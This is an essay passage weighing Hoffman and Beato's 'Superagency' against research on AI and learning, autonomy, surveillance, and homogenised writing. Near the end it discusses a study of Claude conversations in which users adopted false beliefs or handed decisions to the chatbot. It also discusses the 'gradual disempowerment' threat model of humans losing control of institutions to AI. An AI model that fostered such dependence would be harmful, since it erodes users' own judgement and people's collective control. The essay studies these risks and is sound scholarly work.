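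*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment on AI, with nearly a thousand mathematics students at a school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students practised in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. One group had only textbooks and notes, another had a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third had a tutor that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions. The ordinary version raised practice grades by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than the group without AI. Students who had used the hint-giving version largely avoided this loss. Both tutors ran on GPT-4, so much of the difference came from the instructions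 their designers gave them.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar loss among adults after 10 to 15 minutes with GPT-5. In the better controlled of their two experiments on fractions, participants practised with or without the model and then attempted three problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 71%, compared with 77% for those who had not. In a reading test the figures were 76% and 89%, and the AI group also skipped more questions. Participants who had mainly asked for answers did worst on the fractions, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the type of use may not have caused that difference.

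The tasks were small, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI without warning. Annoyance may explain some of the skipping, since participants earned the same whether or not they tried. The researchers do not know whether the effect would last a day or grow over a year.

AI can also leave people knowing more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, whose average was 56.3%. A week later, the group was still 3.9 points ahead.

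How people used the tool helps reconcile the two sets of results. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly used it to get answers. Among Contractor and Reyes's AI users, only 9% used it purely to do the work for them, and when those students wrote alone a week later, their essays were no better than the control group's. Another 27% had it do some of the work but also worked with it themselves, and they scored higher than the control group on both tests. The undergraduates also knew that they would be tested and that their pay depended on how they did.

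AI can hinder experienced people too when they are learning something new. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of heavier reliance on AI were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users who had reached elite contests. The elite programmers may have used AI to practise more effectively, but people who learn well anyway may also be more likely to reach those contests.

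Fan reviewed such studies and concludes that AI reliably improves people's performance while they use it, but that its effect on what they can do alone ranges from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. No study yet supports a claim about the whole population. Companies can see millions of conversations but not what users learned from them, and the experiments that measure learning involve about a thousand people at most.

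### When losing a skill is a fair trade

A defender of the comparison can accept all this and reply that people give up skills for good reasons. Most drivers care more about reaching their destination than about memorising a city. *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (Askitas, 2025) places LLMs in a long history of outsourcing that runs from digestion to cognition. Cooking does some of the stomach's work, and few people would give it up to get better at digesting raw grain.

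The reply works when the skill has no other use and the tool will remain available. Liu and colleagues respond to the comparison with calculators by pointing out that pupils need fractions to learn algebra and reading comprehension to read critically. Bastani and colleagues add that AI makes mistakes, so its users need enough skill to check its answers.

GPS also shows how a convenience can become a necessity. O'Connor and Gallaher estimate that a 30-day outage would cost the United States $30.3 billion, about a third of it in shipping and other maritime activity. They note that some industries adopted GPS for convenience and may no longer use their older methods. Each port may have made a reasonable choice, but together they have lost much of their backup.

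People may also misjudge what they are giving up. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, participants did better with AI than they did afterwards without it. Someone in that position could easily mistake the tool's ability for their own.

The tenant probably loses little by using a model to read her eviction letter, since she may never receive another. But a trainee at the legal-aid office who gives every letter to the model may never learn to notice a wrong deadline, a skill her future clients will need her to have.

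## Networked autonomy: does connection through AI leave people freer?

Hoffman and Beato devote a chapter of *Superagency* to "networked autonomy", the idea that depending on others can make people freer. A driver depends on road builders, on whoever maintains the traffic lights, and on thousands of strangers keeping to their own side of the road. She is less independent than someone walking alone across a field, but she can choose among far more places to go.

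Autonomy also differs from capability. A courier in a fast van can travel further than a walker, but if the company's app decides every stop, the extra range mostly serves the company. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They do not count acting on values that came from pressure or manipulation as empowerment, even when the person acts very effectively.

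The argument has three premises. First, freedom depends on shared systems and rules as well as on being left alone. Second, when many people use AI, each of them benefits from the others' use. Third, a tool that follows its user's directions leaves the choices with the user. The conclusion is that using AI together gives people more autonomy. Hoffman states all three premises in his newspaper essay on liberty. He puts the first in nearly the same terms, writing that a society with competing ideas of the good life "requires both negative liberty and positive liberty to thrive". Hoffman and Beato also hold the conclusion, but the inference from these premises to it is a reconstruction.

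That step needs more support, because other people's use of a technology can take away the option of living without it. An essay in Fortune (2025) makes this case about the car. Mid-century American cities offered trains, trams, buses and walkable neighbourhoods. Then highway subsidies, cheap loans and suburban sprawl increased the distances people had to travel, which required more cars. More than 100 million Americans now owe $1.6 trillion on their cars. Cars helped doctors reach patients at home, but their spread also left shops beyond walking distance. Since policy did much of the damage, Hoffman and Beato could reply that better policy would have kept the benefit without making people dependent on cars. Networked autonomy would then depend on how people build the network as well as on having one.

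### Berlin's two liberties

Hoffman's essay is an edited version of the Isaiah Berlin lecture he gave in London in December 2024. Berlin distinguished two kinds of liberty in a 1958 lecture at Oxford. In Hoffman's summary, negative liberty is freedom from outside constraint and interference, and positive liberty is freedom to take actions that help a person realise their full potential. A girl whom nobody forbids to become a doctor has the negative liberty to do so, but she lacks the positive liberty if there is no school within reach. Hoffman therefore counts schools, public utilities and law enforcement among the things that make people free.

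Berlin described positive liberty mainly as being one's own master. Hoffman's version is closer to capability, which makes it easier to conclude that a useful technology makes people freer. But a well-run clinic may do a great deal for a patient's potential without giving the patient any say in how it works.

Hoffman repeats Berlin's main warning, that rulers who claim to know a person's better self may force that person to live up to it. He thinks ChatGPT avoids this danger because its users can always redirect it. That ability gives people some protection from their own chatbots, but it doesn't protect them from systems that someone else uses on them.

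Berlin also thought that good things conflict, and that no formula settles which should prevail. "Freedom for the pike is death for the minnows," as he put it. Hoffman applies this to an imaginary city with AI cameras on every street. A blind pensioner could walk home alone at night in a diamond necklace, but nobody could go anywhere unobserved. Hoffman expects people to want both safety and privacy, and recommends imperfect compromises that they keep revising.

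### Perfect control

Hoffman's first harder case is a car that will not start for a drunk driver. Cabin sensors measure alcohol through breath and touch, and AI cameras can help confirm that the reading is the driver's and not a passenger's. The driver can call an Uber or wait. Congress had already passed legislation that could require such systems in new cars as early as 2026, though Hoffman doubted that it would happen so soon, if ever.

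Few people would defend a right to drive drunk, and everyone else on the road benefits if cars lock out drunk drivers. But suppose a man has had three glasses of wine when his wife has a heart attack, an hour from the nearest ambulance. He may be right to break the law, and a court could excuse him afterwards, but a locked car would prevent him from driving whatever his reasons.

Hoffman and Beato also discuss this car in their book. In a passage quoted in a reader's blog post, *AI Optimism, Agency and the Social Contract* (2026), they write that almost all laws depend largely on a person's "voluntary decision to comply with them". Police matter, but much of this compliance comes from trust and shared norms. The blogger wonders whether people would accept the same lock for seat belt rules or speed limits, which many now follow only some of the time.

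The second case is real. MSG Entertainment, which owns Madison Square Garden in New York, scans the faces of people arriving at its venues and turns away lawyers whose firms are suing it, even if they hold valid tickets. The ban covers everyone at the firm, including lawyers not involved in the lawsuit. Hoffman sees this as a step towards "perfect control", where whoever sets a policy can enforce it every time. He writes that the individual then has neither kind of liberty, because "AI is making all the choices".

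MSG Entertainment chose whom to ban, and face-scanning software made the ban practical to enforce, since doormen could not have memorised the faces of every lawyer at several large firms. The scanner left the choice with its user, as Hoffman and Beato's premise requires, but that user was the company, and the lawyer at the door could not redirect its use.

Hoffman imagines a society with automatic fines for every jaywalker, noisy party and dog off its lead. He finds it "absurd, intolerable, even inhumane", although the laws already exist. Legislators wrote many of these laws expecting patchy enforcement, however, and if a city fined every jaywalker, voters might soon get the offence repealed. Lawyers banned from Madison Square Garden have no vote on its rules, so they can only sue or stay away.

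### Control by contract

Hoffman predicts that controls like the alcohol lock will appear first in contracts and terms of service. A delivery firm might fit them to its trucks, a rental company might require them, or an insurer might offer a discount to drivers who accept them.

Even though the discount is voluntary, it can make refusing the sensor expensive. Suppose an insurer charges $1,200 a year and takes off $200 for drivers with the sensor. Most careful drivers accept. Those who refuse include some people who value their privacy and a larger share of people who drink than before, so the group's claims rise and the insurer raises its price to $1,800. Drivers with the sensor still pay $1,000, so refusing it now costs $800 a year.

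Contracts have advantages over laws here. Customers can leave, competitors can try other terms, and a company can drop a bad scheme faster than Congress can repeal a statute. This fits with how *Superagency* favors learning from use. But these advantages depend on customers having alternatives, and the previous sections gave reasons to doubt that people on large platforms always have them.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, argue that freedom requires both enough autonomy and not being dominated by others. Philosophers usually call a person dominated when someone else can interfere with them at will, even if they never do. A driver whose insurer has always behaved well is still dominated if the insurer can start selling the sensor readings next year. Trusting the insurer's good intentions doesn't change that, but an enforceable limit on what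 it may do with the readings would, along with a right to have a human review mistakes.

Hoffman thinks people will come to trust AI by using it. He also wants governments to use AI centrally, for example to track epidemics and manage scarce water, and thinks people who already use it for their own purposes will be readier to agree. Personal use would teach them something about what AI can do but much less about whether to trust the institution in charge, so a lawyer may use ChatGPT every day and still object to the scanner at the arena.

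### AI that knows a person's habits

Personal data raises the same question of who is in charge. In his New York Times essay *A.I. Will Empower Humanity*, Hoffman (2025) starts from a game in which people ask ChatGPT to draw their current lives from everything it knows about them. He compares the results to those of a capable carnival mind reader, who mixes safe bets with more specific details.

Hoffman then imagines AI that knows its user much better. It might find that someone's stress falls more after playing World of Warcraft than after a walk in nature, or warn a book buyer that they have only a 10% chance of reading past page 6. He asks whether people lose something of their human nature by relying less on hunches and gut reactions, or whether they lose more by holding back their appetite for "rationalism and enlightenment".

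Sam Buntz, a Chicago novelist, attacked the essay in *Beware the tech overlord's promise of 'enlightenment' through AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). He thinks Hoffman treats people as fully known. In his view, AI captures only the self that people project online, which is often inauthentic, and misses the private self. He objects that this leaves no room for imagination, conscience or trying something new.

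Buntz reads too much into the examples. A buyer can ignore a warning about a book, and a person who learns that walks do little for their stress can still go for walks. People also deceive themselves about their habits, and a record can correct them. But Buntz is right about novelty. The system predicts whether a reader will finish a book from what they have finished before, and a reader who always follows the prediction will never find out when it was wrong. Some books are also worth buying for a few pages, even if the reader never finishes them.

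A more practical objection is that other people may see the user's profile. A record of what calms someone down also shows when they are stressed. A games company could use it to offer a purchase when the user is most stressed, an employer could use it to decide who can cope with promotion, and a spouse's lawyer could ask for it in a custody case. This is close to Zuboff's complaint about companies that predict behaviour for profit, but it applies even if the AI company behaves perfectly. The case for self-knowledge is good as long as the user controls the record. Keeping the record on the user's own device would help, though a court could still demand it.

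### Beato's answer to Orwell

Beato told Keen On America that there will be nothing Orwellian about the AI revolution, because technology has so far tended to give individuals more power. He was more measured than Hoffman about whether the big technology companies deserve trust.

The history of personal computers and phones supports Hoffman's view. But the need for labour was part of what limited surveillance in the past. A secret police force needed people to listen to tapped calls and follow dissidents. AI can do much of that work at very little cost, so the history is a poor guide to what a determined government could do now.

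Superagency's positive examples are better. Pol.is is an online tool for large discussions. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, but cannot reply, which removes most of the incentive to quarrel. The software then groups people by how they voted and shows which statements win support across the groups. Taiwan used it in 2015 while working out how to regulate Uber. Remesh also collects and compares answers from a large group, usually in a live session with a moderator.

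These tools come closest to achieving networked autonomy. A participant can influence a decision that nobody could make alone, and can see where opponents agree. This fits Beato's remark that individual agency is meant as a starting point, much as individual liberty was for the founders of American democracy. But somebody still chooses the question, and somebody has to act on the answer. If a government consults a hundred thousand people on Pol.is and then does as it pleases, they have had no influence on its decision.

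### Who decides in conversations with Claude

Most people meet AI in private conversation, where the user gives the instructions. Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, using an automated tool so that no researcher had to read private messages. One model screened out conversations where the risks they were studying hardly arose, such as purely technical work. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks. A user might come away with false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or hand over personal decisions, for instance by asking for a complete message to send to a partner.

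Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for personal decisions. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

These figures measure the potential for harm. Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018%, a user appeared to have acted against their own values. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, writing "It wasn't me." Sharma and colleagues consider both rates a lower bound, because users who regret something later may never return to tell the chatbot.

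Claude had seldom pushed these users toward a particular choice. They asked what to do, accepted the answer with little resistance, and came back for the next step. This is a problem for the premise that directing a tool keeps the choice with the user, because these users could have redirected Claude at any point but directed it to decide for them.

Hoffman and Beato could reply, with good reason, that the great majority of conversations raised no such concern, and that handing over a decision can itself be a free choice, as when a patient trusts a doctor. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference alone is not disempowerment. Their study has no comparison group, so nobody knows what these users would have done without Claude. They might have taken worse advice from a friend or a fortune-teller.

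The data also come from only one company's chatbot. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether the risk was spread across many people or concentrated in a few. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Anthropic was also studying its own product. It acknowledged in a later post that analyses from AI laboratories "often answer the lab's questions", and it has let three outside research institutions design and run their own studies of Claude's use.

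The users' ratings hurt the book's argument more than the low rates help it. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but it stayed high among those who had acted on false beliefs. Iterative deployment relies on companies noticing what goes wrong in use, and a company that judged by approval would mistake some of these conversations for successes.

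Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Theirs was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they used it to pick the best answers to prompts designed to invite disempowerment, the share of disempowering answers changed little. Developers would probably have to train against such answers deliberately. Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not establish why, but people may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

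### Better stories, more alike

AI can serve individuals well while people as a group lose something. For a 2024 paper in Science Advances, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories. Some wrote unaided, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Readers found the stories with AI ideas better written and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers improved the most. But the stories with AI ideas resembled one another more than the unaided ones did.

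Each writer had a good reason to take the help, but readers had less variety to choose from as a result. This is the opposite of the doctor's car, where one person's use widens other people's options. Later work suggests that some groups lose more than others. In a 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, Indian and American participants wrote about subjects such as food and festivals using an AI that suggested how to continue. The suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'.

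AI need not make people's ideas more alike. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 800 people in which each participant saw ideas from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with ideas from AI. When participants saw many AI ideas, the group's ideas became more varied, although individual ideas were no more creative. Much therefore depends on whether a tool gives everyone similar suggestions or different ones. Companies could design tools for variety, and writers who notice the sameness have a reason to avoid it, as when an applicant wants a cover letter to stand out.

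### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues raise the most far-reaching objection, that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI rebels and no one makes an obviously foolish choice. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people. Employers needed workers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and artists needed an audience and one another. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions can carry on without people.

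A firm can sensibly replace its accountants with AI if the AI is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes, and so can every other firm. But the accountants then lose the power to refuse to sign false accounts or to resign together. If most work goes the same way, governments will come to depend more on taxes from a few AI companies than on taxes from workers, and will have more reason to listen to those companies. A firm or country that held back from using AI would lose ground to those that adopted it.

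Sharma and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the earlier one, add an intermediate stage. People will probably compete first against other people who work with AI. If those teams win because they are faster, and their members let the AI make the value judgements, important work could drift away from what anyone wants while people are still nominally doing it.

Hoffman and Beato again propose giving people direct access to the technology. In *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, Hoffman wants billions of people to have this access, and wants technology to strengthen "individual and collective agency". People with capable AI of their own could scrutinise a budget, organise a campaign or start a rival firm. That would help, but access to AI does not by itself give people leverage. If a company no longer needs its accountants, giving each of them an excellent chatbot does not restore their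 bargaining power.

A better reply is that political power has never rested on work alone. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians in most democracies court them because they vote. Norway's government has drawn enormous revenue from oil since the 1970s and still answers to its citizens. Institutions can resist the tendency that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Norway, however, was a well-established democracy before it found oil. Many states that found oil under weaker institutions have done much worse. If AI resembles oil in this respect, voters would need to secure their control over governments and companies while both still depend on them. Relying on learning from use would be dangerous, because voters might discover the need to act only when it was too late.
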